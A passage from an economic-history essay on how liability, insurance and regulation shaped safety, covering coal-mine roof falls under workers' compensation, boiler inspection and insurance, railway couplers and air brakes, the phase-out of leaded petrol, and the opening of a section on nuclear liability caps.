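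The laws also gave mine owners a reason to improve safety. Insurers inspected mines or reviewed their records and charged safer ones less, and the Stonega company organised first-aid teams and more training. But these measures did not stop roof falls. Conditions in each room changed constantly, and the miner could guard against accidents at the lowest cost because he was already there. To do this itself, a company would have needed many more supervisors, each walking long distances underground to visit perhaps sixty men in a day. A factory foreman could see sixty men in about two hours, or watch them all from a catwalk. Fishback and Kantor conclude that mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to prevent the extra accidents.

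If this account is correct, the coal result supports the claim about fixes and incentives. The miner was best able to prevent a roof fall, but the law weakened his incentive to do so and strengthened the incentive of his employer, who had no cheap way to prevent one. An observer in 1910 could have predicted the result from the piece rates and the layout of the mines.

But Fishback and Kantor present this account as speculation, and they cannot rule out that states with compensation laws simply recorded more of their mining deaths. Better recording is less likely to be the whole explanation because a death underground is hard to hide, federal agencies collected statistics specifically for coal mines, and reports of deaths generally rose much less than reports of other injuries after the laws passed. Comparing roof falls with explosions or haulage accidents would be a better test, because a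 miner's decision about his own props should have affected mainly the roof falls.

Fishback and Kantor also say that the miners were no worse off, since they chose to give up some safety for higher earnings and better protection. That is true only if the miners judged the danger accurately. After looking at factory workers who resisted guards and goggles, Crawford concluded that people tend to notice small daily inconveniences and give too little weight to rare disasters.

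The cost of supervising a mine depended partly on how the coal was mined. Aldrich explains that American operators used the room-and-pillar method, which left pillars of coal to hold up the roof and scattered miners among many rooms, because coal and timber were cheap. British mines packed waste rock under the roof and kept the men closer together, which made them easier to supervise. Between 1900 and 1904, 3.5 of every thousand American bituminous miners died each year, compared with 1.3 in Britain. American companies had developed their methods when a death cost them very little. By the time the law made deaths more expensive for them, changing the layout of a mine would have been a much bigger job than putting a guard on a saw.

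More recent studies suggest that moral hazard depends on the kind of injury. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1990), using modern American data, found that workers' compensation reduced fatal accidents. Most other modern studies find that more generous benefits go with more non-fatal injuries. Workers may take less care to avoid injuries they expect to recover from, and minor injuries are easier to fake. Employers also save more by preventing a death than a sprain. As with the early laws, better reporting may explain some of the increase in non-fatal injuries, and researchers cannot be sure that their estimates exclude this effect.

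### Insurance premiums and a firm's own record

A compensation law makes safety profitable only if a firm's costs depend on its own accidents. The largest companies insured themselves, so they paid for every injury directly. Most small firms bought policies, and Aldrich reports that their premiums were essentially the same whatever their accident record. He found that the laws had little effect on these firms. A small factory that halved its injuries saved its insurer money but gained almost nothing itself, so *D* was close to zero for that factory, even though its workers were entitled to the same benefits as other workers.

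Insurers used experience rating, but mostly for whole industries and states. The main rate-setting body calculated an accident rate for each industry from national figures and adjusted it for the generosity of each state's benefits. Insurers and state funds then adjusted individual firms' premiums based on inspections and past claims, but Fishback and Kantor note that this last step was less accurate. A coal company's premium therefore reflected the general danger of coal mining better than the company's own safety record, which gave the company much less financial reason to be safer than other mines.

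Insurers had difficulty basing a small firm's premium on its safety record, partly because deaths were too rare. In manufacturing at the time, about two workers in every thousand died in accidents each year. A factory with 5,000 workers could expect about ten deaths a year, enough for an insurer to notice an improvement fairly soon. A workshop with twenty workers could expect about one death every 25 years. A decade without a death there could be due to good management or luck, so an insurer that cut the premium after such a decade, or doubled it after one death, would mostly have been responding to chance. Minor injuries were far more common and gave the insurer more information, but they were easier to conceal.

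Insurers partly solved the problem by giving discounts for particular safety measures, as well as basing premiums partly on an employer's accident record. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether a saw had a guard, and the discount gave the owner of a small workshop a reason to fit one without waiting 25 years for accident figures to show that it worked.

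## Steam boilers and railway couplers

Boiler insurers were sending inspectors into factories about half a century before American states adopted workers' compensation. Inspection suited boilers well, because a corroded plate is visible before it fails. But inspection could do little until engineers knew what made boilers burst, and they disagreed about this for much of the nineteenth century. By contrast, American railways had a safe coupler for joining cars by the 1880s, but it was of little use to any one company until the others fitted it too.

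### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. It bursts when the pressure exceeds what its weakest part can bear. Sometimes the pressure rises because someone has wedged the safety valve shut or put too much weight on it. More often, rust and wear weaken the boiler until it cannot hold normal pressure. Low water is dangerous because it leaves metal exposed to the fire with nothing to cool it. Once a plate tears, the pressure drops. The remaining water is far above its usual boiling point, so it turns rapidly into steam and throws the wreckage about.

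Marten set out much of this explanation in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* in 1866. He was chief engineer to an English boiler insurer and had collected every case he could find since 1800. These 1,046 explosions killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them. Nine were due to outside events such as lightning, and the rest divided almost evenly among worn or corroded metal (145), excess pressure (137), faulty construction or neglected repairs (125), collapsed internal tubes (119) and low water or other causes of overheating (114). No single device could have prevented all of these explosions, but an inspector who examined the whole boiler had a chance of catching most of the causes.

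Many people could not believe that steam pressure alone did so much damage. Some thought that steam split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. An English jury accepted this theory as late as 1866, in a case where Marten blamed a manhole that had weakened the boiler's shell. Investigators also found it hard to tell the first tear in the metal from the destruction that followed. Owners who blamed exploding gases had little reason to pay for stronger plates or to look for rust.

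### Steamboats and the first federal safety laws

Steamboats made boiler explosions a national problem in the United States. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that Congress discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824, but members had almost no information about boilers and the proposal died. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

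*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The investigators showed that water did not break down into explosive gases inside a boiler, and that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that the more water they injected into very hot steam, the further the pressure fell, contrary to the popular belief that the water would flash into a burst of high pressure.

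These results were slow to reach the people who ran boilers. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 additional copies. The causes were still in dispute a decade later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report containing long extracts from the old one.

Meanwhile, mechanics on the rivers made progress by trial and error. They knew that explosions were associated with low water, but not why. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. A separately powered pump solved this problem and came into wide use just before 1852. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads spread at about the same time. As in Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule, engineers were improving a design that had already become standard.

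Legislation came more slowly. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles as opposition from boat owners, disagreement about causes, and doubts about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property. In April 1838, an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. The law required owners to pay an inspector $5 per visit but gave inspectors no standard to apply, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence. This should have raised the damages owners expected to pay, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too few assets to collect from.

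The law of 1852 was much stricter. It limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order changes and license engineers, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case. The western owners had reasons to support the law that had little to do with safety. It made the government pay for inspection, as they wanted, and at their urging Congress dropped the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

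Langlois and colleagues estimated how many explosions and deaths occurred on the western rivers for each mile that a passenger or crew member travelled. Averaging their annual rates over the periods between the laws gives:

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

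The death rate fell by about two-thirds after each of the 1838 and 1852 laws, but travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. After allowing for this trend, crowding and the age of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law and a large effect of the 1852 law. From the earlier pattern, they projected 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1853 and 0.37 in 1860. The actual rate was 0.22 in both years. On these estimates, the 1852 law quickly made an improvement that would otherwise have taken many years.

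The evidence is limited because only eight years of data follow the law, and the new pumps and gauges were spreading at the same time. But when the three economists tested 1848 and 1850 as false dates for the law, the effect disappeared, which makes coincidence less likely. They attribute much of the effect to the annual water-pressure test. Not every government requirement succeeded. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced and working engineers resisted.

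The improvement before 1852 also needs an explanation, since the law had given owners so little to fear. An owner whose boiler burst could lose the boat. Langlois and colleagues note that the share of boats with five or more owners fell from 32% in 1840 to 14% in 1860. Someone who owns a sixth of a boat gets only a sixth of the benefit from training and watching its engineer, while a sole owner gets all of it. Their statistical work did not test this idea.

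### Insurance and inspection in factories

Private organizations, rather than the state, began inspecting factory boilers in Britain. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect one another's boilers, and in 1859 another English company added an insurance policy to the inspection. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper of about 1916, traces the American boiler insurance business to these examples. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a complaint that factory boilers had no inspection whatever, even though people with little training often ran them.

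In 1857, several young businessmen who worked with steam power formed a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut. According to the company history of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB), American boilers were then exploding almost once every four days, and factory owners took it for granted that they would lose a worker or two. The club's members reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and give the insurer, which employed the inspectors, a reason to do it well. They founded the company in 1866.

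In the early days, insuring a plant with two boilers for $4,000 cost between $40 and $60 a year. By Fitch's time, the industry spent about half of its premium income on inspection. If the insurer spent $20 a year inspecting that plant, it would recover the expense by reducing the annual probability of a total loss by half a percentage point. Fitch warned that insurers who saved much on inspection risked a disproportionate increase in claims.

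The early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings, and only later ones covered deaths and injuries. The insurer therefore had no direct financial stake in workers' lives at first. Inspection still protected workers, because the explosions that killed them also wrecked the insured property.

Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's inspection report for February 1869. Inspectors had examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of which they classed as dangerous. Twenty-two safety valves had too much weight on them. One plate had corroded so badly that an inspector's hammer went through it, and four boilers were beyond repair. The company's president pointed out that many such cases came from places where the law already required annual inspections. Official inspectors only had to do a water-pressure test, which did not reveal corrosion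 or the mineral scale that builds up inside a boiler.

From 1906 to 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 11% of them dangerous. The company had a commercial reason to publicise such figures, and its own staff decided what counted as dangerous. The totals do not show how many boilers would have exploded without the inspections.

### Whether insurance made boilers safer

Explosions remained common long after 1866. The Locomotive, Hartford's journal, had counted about 145 explosions by November 1889, apparently for that year alone. HSB estimates that there were roughly 90 a year in the 1850s. But American industry had far more boilers by 1889, so the rate per boiler may well have fallen. One of the worst disasters was in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, when an explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117.

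Comparing insured with uninsured boilers is a poor test of whether regular inspections prevented explosions. Fitch reported that locomotive boilers, most of them uninsured, had very heavy losses, but they were different machines from factory boilers and worked under different conditions. Even among factories, owners who bought insurance were probably more careful than those who did not. Hartford also refused to insure a boiler until its owner had put it in good repair. Insured boilers would therefore have exploded less often even without later inspections.

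But insurance caused part of that difference, because some owners repaired their boilers to get a policy. To separate the two influences, a historian would need to follow similar boilers in districts that inspectors reached at different times.

The locomotives also provide some evidence that inspection could work without insurance. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, had required railways to get its approval for how they designed, built and inspected their boilers. Fitch reported noticeably fewer explosions in the year or two before he wrote, although that is too short a period to prove much.

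The boiler companies are an early example in a continuing dispute over whether insurers reduce risk or only pay for losses. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can regulate safety better than government. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer bears the loss from any accident, so it gains by preventing accidents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less and win customers from its rivals. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that insurers wrote many of the standards behind fire codes and that car insurers pay for crash tests.

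An insurer may pay for safety measures that no single customer would. A hidden tracking device in one car also deters thieves from stealing others, because they cannot tell which cars have one. The car's owner gets only a small part of that benefit, but a company that insures thousands of cars gets much more, so insurers have offered discounts of about 20% for fitting the device. Similarly, one factory owner would probably not have paid Marten to collect records of a thousand explosions, but Marten's employer could use the results at every boiler it insured.

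The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often act as regulators in this way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites them for cases where insurers failed to control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, accepts that insurance makes an activity safer only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard its policies create.

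Trout also separates this effect from a simpler one, in which firms sometimes buy insurance to get expert inspection, much as they might hire an engineer. Nobody disputes that such advice can prevent losses, and much of Hartford's work fits this description. An explosion could destroy a factory, so owners already had a strong reason to prevent one and mainly lacked the expertise. But if HSB is right that owners regarded explosions as a normal cost of business, many underestimated what they could prevent, and a policy condition could make them act when advice alone would not.

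Conditions for insuring boilers were also unusually favourable. Inspectors could see defects and examined enough boilers to learn which ones failed. Cover was small enough that owners still had good reason to be careful. Until shortly before 1916, insurers considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler the proper average, and some explosions cost owners more than their policies paid. Insurance probably helped, chiefly by paying for competent inspection, but the evidence does not support an estimate of the lives saved.

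### Why couplers needed a common standard

American railway workers joined freight cars with a link and pin. A man stood between the cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. If he mistimed this, the cars could crush his hand or body. McDonald (1993) reports in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history for the Federal Railroad Administration, that people judged a brakeman's experience by the number of fingers he had lost. Stopping the train was dangerous too, because brakemen had to work hand brakes from the tops of moving cars. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

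Engineers had fixes for both dangers. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 and adapted it for long freight trains in about 1887. American Heritage describes a test on the Burlington railway in which a fifty-car train running downhill at forty miles an hour stopped within five hundred feet. Eli Janney's coupler had hooked jaws that locked when two cars met, so nobody had to stand between them.

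Aldrich stresses that air brakes and automatic couplers raised productivity as well as safety, and that railways began to install them after 1888, before any federal law required it. Brakes that the driver could apply to the whole train from the engine let railways run longer, faster trains with fewer brakemen. Crews could also assemble a train more quickly when the cars locked together on contact. Railways therefore stood to gain from the equipment even when an injured worker cost them almost nothing.

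The air brake spread first. By 1891, 75% to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had it, according to notes to a railway history on a Stanford University site. A railway could benefit from its own braked cars immediately if it kept them together.

Couplers were a harder problem because each one had to fit the coupler on the next car, and railways constantly exchanged cars. If a tenth of all cars had the new coupler and yards mixed cars at random, only one joint in a hundred would connect two new couplers. With half the cars equipped, the figure would be one in four, and with nine-tenths it would be about four in five. The first railway to pay for new couplers would get little in return, while the last would get nearly the full benefit, so each could have reason to wait even if all would gain from the change.

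The Master Car Builders' Association, a trade body, worked on common standards for couplers but could not make every railway buy couplers that met them. State laws differed, which made things harder for companies whose cars crossed state lines. Matthias Forney, an engineer and editor, campaigned against coupling injuries in the trade press during the 1870s. ASME, the American engineers' society, credits a later reformer, Lorenzo Coffin, with getting safety rules enacted by Iowa in 1890 and by Congress in 1893. According to American Heritage, everyone ignored the Iowa law.

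Railways generally opposed safety legislation through the 1880s because of its cost, while unions supported it. In 1889–90 the Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident statistics, which made the danger to trainmen clear. McDonald reports that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done.

### What the 1893 Act added

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic, and enough air-braked cars in each train for the driver to control its speed. It set a deadline of 1 January 1898, which the Commission extended to 1 August 1900 at the railways' request. Each violation carried a $100 fine. The Act also took away the railways' assumption-of-risk defence when unlawful equipment injured a worker.

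Aldrich gives these death rates for American trainmen, per thousand employed:

| Cause | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The first coupling figure may belong to 1893, because McDonald's counts for that year, 310 deaths among 179,636 trainmen, give the same rate. Either way, the coupling death rate fell by 55%. The rate among British trainmen, whom the American law did not cover, fell by only about a fifth between 1889 and 1901, from 0.94 to 0.74.

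Much of the American fall came before the deadline. By McDonald's counts, the coupling death rate was 1.01 in 1899, 42% below the 1893 level. Some railways would have bought the equipment anyway, and others may have bought it early because they knew the law was coming, so the timing does not show how much of this fall the Act caused. The slump that began in 1893 also helped, since the railways employed 11% fewer trainmen the following year. American Heritage says that casualties among trainmen dropped by 60% in that year, but McDonald's figures show coupling deaths down by 42% and coupling injuries by 37%.

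Injuries provide better evidence that the law worked. Dividing McDonald's counts by the number of trainmen gives 28.3 coupling injuries per thousand in 1899, 19.9 in 1900 and 11.4 in 1901. The rate fell by 60% in the two years around the final deadline, then stayed between about 11 and 14 until 1908. The only obvious reason for such a large drop at that time is that the law now required every car to have the new coupler. The death rate followed a less clear pattern, falling to 0.63 per thousand in 1902 and rising back to 1.06 in 1904.

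The Act probably made a big difference for couplers, because a common deadline removed each railway's reason to wait for the others. It probably made less difference for brakes, which some railways had already fitted to most of their cars. ASME judges that the Act worked only in combination with decades of development inside the industry. Congress could set a deadline because Janney and Westinghouse had already produced working equipment.

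Coupling and braking deaths together dropped by 2.17 per thousand, but the total death rate fell much less because deaths from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54 per thousand. Aldrich observes that railway work grew more dangerous in booms, when companies ran the railways at their limit, and traffic in 1901 was heavy enough that they employed a third more trainmen than in 1895. Impressed by the 1893 Act, the trainmen's unions won many more equipment rules after 1900, but Aldrich finds that together these had little effect because they dealt with minor risks.

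## Leaded petrol

Safer fuels were available, but the companies behind leaded petrol made their money from the lead. American railways, by contrast, could save money by fitting safer brakes and couplers. Scientists had warned the manufacturers about leaded petrol before filling stations began selling it in February 1923, but the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

### Why companies chose lead

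If the mixture of fuel and air in a petrol engine ignites too early, the engine makes a knocking noise and loses efficiency, and the knocking may damage it. Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* describes how Midgley, who worked for General Motors (GM), found in 1921 that traces of lead prevented knocking. The additive was a compound called tetraethyl lead. Two to four grams per gallon raised the fuel's octane rating, a measure of its resistance to knocking, so carmakers could build engines that compressed the mixture more and produced more power.

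Lead was one of several known remedies for engine knock. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), petrol containing 10–20% alcohol resisted knocking as well as leaded petrol did, and some oil companies sold blends with benzene. Midgley wrote in 1922 that engineers had known about alcohol and benzene for some time. According to a 1970 press report, *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America*, Amoco had been selling lead-free petrol in some areas for half a century.

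Lead's advantage was its price, since a penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol. Alcohol may not have cost much more. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company estimated that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. A gallon of fuel with 10% alcohol would therefore have contained one or two cents' worth, and would have needed a tenth of a gallon less petrol. But Ford competed with GM, and its estimate may have been optimistic.

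GM could also profit from lead. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could win a fifth of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. The following year, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive, in partnership with the chemical company DuPont. The companies would have found it much harder to earn a similar margin on alcohol or benzene, which other firms could also supply.

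### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within days, and the total was seven by some counts. Kovarik also reports ten deaths at a DuPont plant and at least two at GM's site in Dayton, Ohio, though other counts differ. New Jersey closed the Bayway unit, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. A grand jury investigated but brought no charges.

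The companies blamed careless workers and argued that the diluted additive was safe for the public. They could cite a new government study of animals exposed to exhaust, but GM's contract with the Bureau of Mines, which ran the study, gave the company control over the results and when to release them. The physician Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

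On 20 May 1925 the Public Health Service brought more than 100 people from industry and medicine to a conference in Washington. Ethyl's main defence was that its additive had no substitute. Frank Howard of Standard Oil compared the additive to a gift from heaven. Hamilton urged the companies to look for a substitute, and several inventors had hoped to present theirs. The organisers decided that alternatives were outside the conference's scope and ended the conference after one day. A few months later, Howard wrote to GM's head of research that benzene blends prevented knock as well as Ethyl's petrol or better.

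The Surgeon General then appointed six medical experts, who reported in January 1926 that they saw "no good grounds" for a ban. They had only about seven months and relied on a study of garage and filling-station workers. They assessed the general public's exposure using an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik objects that an engine can store lead only when it is new, so the test greatly understated how much would reach the street. The experts warned that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease and said that the investigation must continue, but independent research stalled for about forty years.

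### How the industry set the standard of proof

Robert Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director, ran a laboratory named after GM's head of research, and held a professorship at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that people had always absorbed lead and that the body could get rid of it. He also argued that lead did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. In his experiments, subjects ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. Until 1980, doctors diagnosed lead poisoning using thresholds from this work, which were 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children.

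This approach made harm to the public very hard to detect. Kehoe looked for symptoms that a doctor could see in an examination, so a small loss of intelligence did not count as harm. He also assumed that the lead he found in ordinary people was natural, when much of it came from industry. A study that compared heavily exposed people with ordinary people would underestimate the damage, because both groups had absorbed too much lead.

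Ethyl did not need to prove its product safe because it could insist that critics prove harm, while the industry paid for most of the research that could have shown it. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers linked lead poisoning to behaviour problems in 20 children. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered him research funding and threatened to sue when he refused it. His research did not continue.

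Kovarik has long criticised the industry, and the records do not prove that Kehoe doubted his own conclusions. But the company that profited from the product also employed the main authority on its dangers. Whether a fix meets Sarewitz and Nelson's second rule, that people must be able to measure its effect, therefore depends partly on who pays for the measurements.

### Why victims could not make producers pay

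The workers at Bayway fell ill within weeks, in one building, while making one company's product, so the companies quickly had good reason to make their plants safer. Kovarik reports that they did so but overlooked the danger to the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in April 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed.

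Suppose lead from exhaust raises the number of heart attacks in a city from 100 to 105 a year. No doctor can tell which five the lead caused, so each of the 105 patients can show only about a 5% chance that lead was responsible. American courts normally require proof that the defendant's product more probably than not caused the injury, so all 105 would lose. No-fault liability would not help them, because they would still have to prove the cause.

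Real victims faced further obstacles to winning damages. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated that petrol supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. The rest came from sources such as paint, factories and the solder in food cans. The petrol had come from many refineries and been burned in millions of cars. A child might have done badly at school for many other reasons, and few parents would have thought of lead. A producer could therefore expect to pay damages (*D* in the decision rule) close to zero, however large the total harm.

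Delay also gave the original owners time to leave the business. GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to a small Virginia paper company in 1962, before most of the important research on low exposures to lead.

### How carmakers came to need unleaded petrol

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, made the first serious challenge to Kehoe. He had been trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had learned to exclude it, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for a natural level. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. The two men gave opposing evidence to a Senate committee in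 1966, and later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments supported Patterson.

Patterson's results alone did not take lead out of petrol. Meanwhile, public anger about smog was pushing Congress towards strict limits on other exhaust gases. The Clean Air Act of December 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM preferred to meet these limits with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system in which platinum helps turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and stops it working. Schwartz and colleagues reported that leaded fuel raised emissions of unburned fuel by 500% in later cars with the most advanced converters.

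GM had been developing converters since at least 1958, but it had little reason to sell them before the law required cleaner cars. It changed its position on lead shortly before the Act passed. GM had introduced the additive but no longer earned anything from it, and now needed it removed from petrol. In February 1970 its president, Edward Cole, told Business Week (1970) that GM knew of no way to meet the particle limits it expected if petrol contained lead. In UPI's *GM chief thinks Detroit can eliminate pollution* (1970), he predicted that emission controls would keep the petrol engine in use for at least 20 years. Wagner's *Motor Gasoline and Automotive Air Pollution* (1971) records that GM and Ford also announced in 1970 that they would design nearly all their new cars to run on unleaded petrol.

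Some large oil refiners were already promoting unleaded petrol, but others feared the industry would have to spend $2 billion to $5 billion on new equipment. Ethyl opposed the change.

From the mid-1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters. It also wanted to reduce lead in all petrol to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how few scientists would publicly support the first health proposal in 1972. Ethyl sued over the eventual rule and won before a panel of judges, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld it, holding that the EPA could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm. Regulators could therefore act on evidence about the whole population that would not have won damages for any single victim.

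### Trading lead credits

The EPA postponed the health limits until 1979 and at first applied them to a refinery's average across all its petrol, leaded and unleaded (Newell and Rogers, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, 2003). In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to weaken the rules. Most refiners initially supported this. But several large ones had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and they realised that weaker rules would mainly help competitors that had not. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* gives this as one reason the refiners changed their minds, along with strong public opposition to the administration's plan.

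In 1982 the EPA tightened the rules, limiting leaded petrol to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and let refiners trade lead credits. A refinery that used 1.0 gram per gallon could sell the unused 0.1 gram as a credit to another refinery, which could then use 1.2 grams per gallon in an equal amount of petrol. Small refineries with old equipment could buy credits to get more time to meet the limit, and large ones earned money by going below it. The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refiners could save credits from 1985 and use them until the end of 1987.

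Traded credits rose from about 7% of all lead used in mid-1983 to more than half by mid-1987. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving credits cut the cost of the phase-down by hundreds of millions of dollars but probably increased violations. Hundreds of fuel blenders, mainly large service stations, found they could earn credits by adding alcohol to leaded petrol. Their reports were full of errors, and the EPA struggled to check them.

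### What the EPA expected to gain

Schwartz and colleagues prepared the EPA's cost-benefit analysis for the 1985 rule. They published these estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| Benefit: less high blood pressure and related disease in adults | 5,897 |
| Benefit: lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Benefit: medical care and extra teaching for children | 600 |
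| Benefit: less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Benefit: better fuel economy | 187 |

The EPA did not rely on the blood-pressure research because it was so new. Even without it, the rule's estimated benefits exceeded its costs by $1.3 billion. The estimate of the benefits to children was probably far too low, since it left out any lasting damage that treatment and teaching could not reverse.

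Unleaded petrol was expected to save motorists about 0.17 cents a mile in maintenance, or 3.4 cents a gallon for a car that travelled 20 miles on a gallon. That was more than the extra cost of making it, which was less than two cents a gallon. But unleaded petrol cost about seven cents a gallon more at the pump, and many motorists still preferred leaded. About 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded.

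The average blood lead level of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The reduction of lead in petrol was clearly a major cause, though other sources of lead may also have declined. Blood lead had followed the amount of lead used in petrol from season to season, rising in summer when people drove more. Experiments that used chemically distinctive lead in petrol also indicated that about half of the lead in people's blood came from petrol.

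Other countries followed over several decades. Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The programme had led the campaign for a worldwide phase-out for 19 years.

### Whether regulation or incentives removed the lead

One reading of this history is that regulators defeated an industry with strong financial reasons to resist. Ethyl and the other additive makers resisted to the end. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that took part in the litigation, lists attempts to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985. Another reading is that regulation succeeded because carmakers, a more powerful industry, had come to need unleaded petrol.

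By the best estimate, from Newell and Rogers, health limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the reduction in lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. The limits also made the reduction happen sooner. By 1981, lead use had fallen to a level that new cars alone would not have achieved until about 1987. Schwartz and colleagues expected leaded petrol to keep at least a fifth of the market without the 1985 rule, partly because so many drivers were putting it in cars that needed unleaded.

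Regulation created the carmakers' incentive. GM knew about converters for more than a decade before it used them. It began fitting them because the Clean Air Act made dirty exhaust a threat to its business. Similarly, large refiners defended the lead limits in 1982 because they had invested to meet earlier limits. In both cases, the law gave firms a reason to support further restrictions. Congress could pass the 1970 law despite its concentrated costs and diffuse benefits because smog, unlike lead, was visible to voters.

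The case fits the claim about fixes and incentives. Lead stayed in petrol for decades while a workable substitute existed and the sellers profited from not using it. The one qualification is that the makers of the additive never gained a reason to remove it. It was enough that their customers, the refiners, had to meet the limits on lead and that carmakers needed unleaded fuel.

Schwartz (1994) notes that the federal housing department had little success in removing lead paint from American homes, and gives the EPA's detailed estimate of benefits as one reason the effort to remove lead from petrol was more successful. Another possible reason is that landlords and homeowners had much less need than carmakers to get rid of lead. But the comparison is not a clean test of either explanation, because removing the paint would have cost billions of dollars, against a little over $500 million a year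 for petrol.

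## Nuclear power plants

The makers of leaded petrol paid almost nothing for the harm they did because nobody could trace a particular illness to their product. A large release of radiation would be easy to trace to a nuclear power plant, but the plant's owner may be judgment-proof, because the damage could exceed everything it owns. Since 1957, American law has also capped what owners must pay. The industry still ran its plants far better after 1979 than before, for two financial reasons that did not depend on paying victims: a reactor earns nothing while it stands idle, and one company's accident could turn the public and the government against every other company's plants.

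### The liability cap of 1957

In the 1950s, American electricity companies could not buy enough insurance to run a reactor. Insurers usually based premiums on past losses, and commercial reactors had no history of losses. The worst accident might also have cost more than all the insurers together were willing to cover. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act*, the lack of insurance made it virtually impossible for plants to operate.

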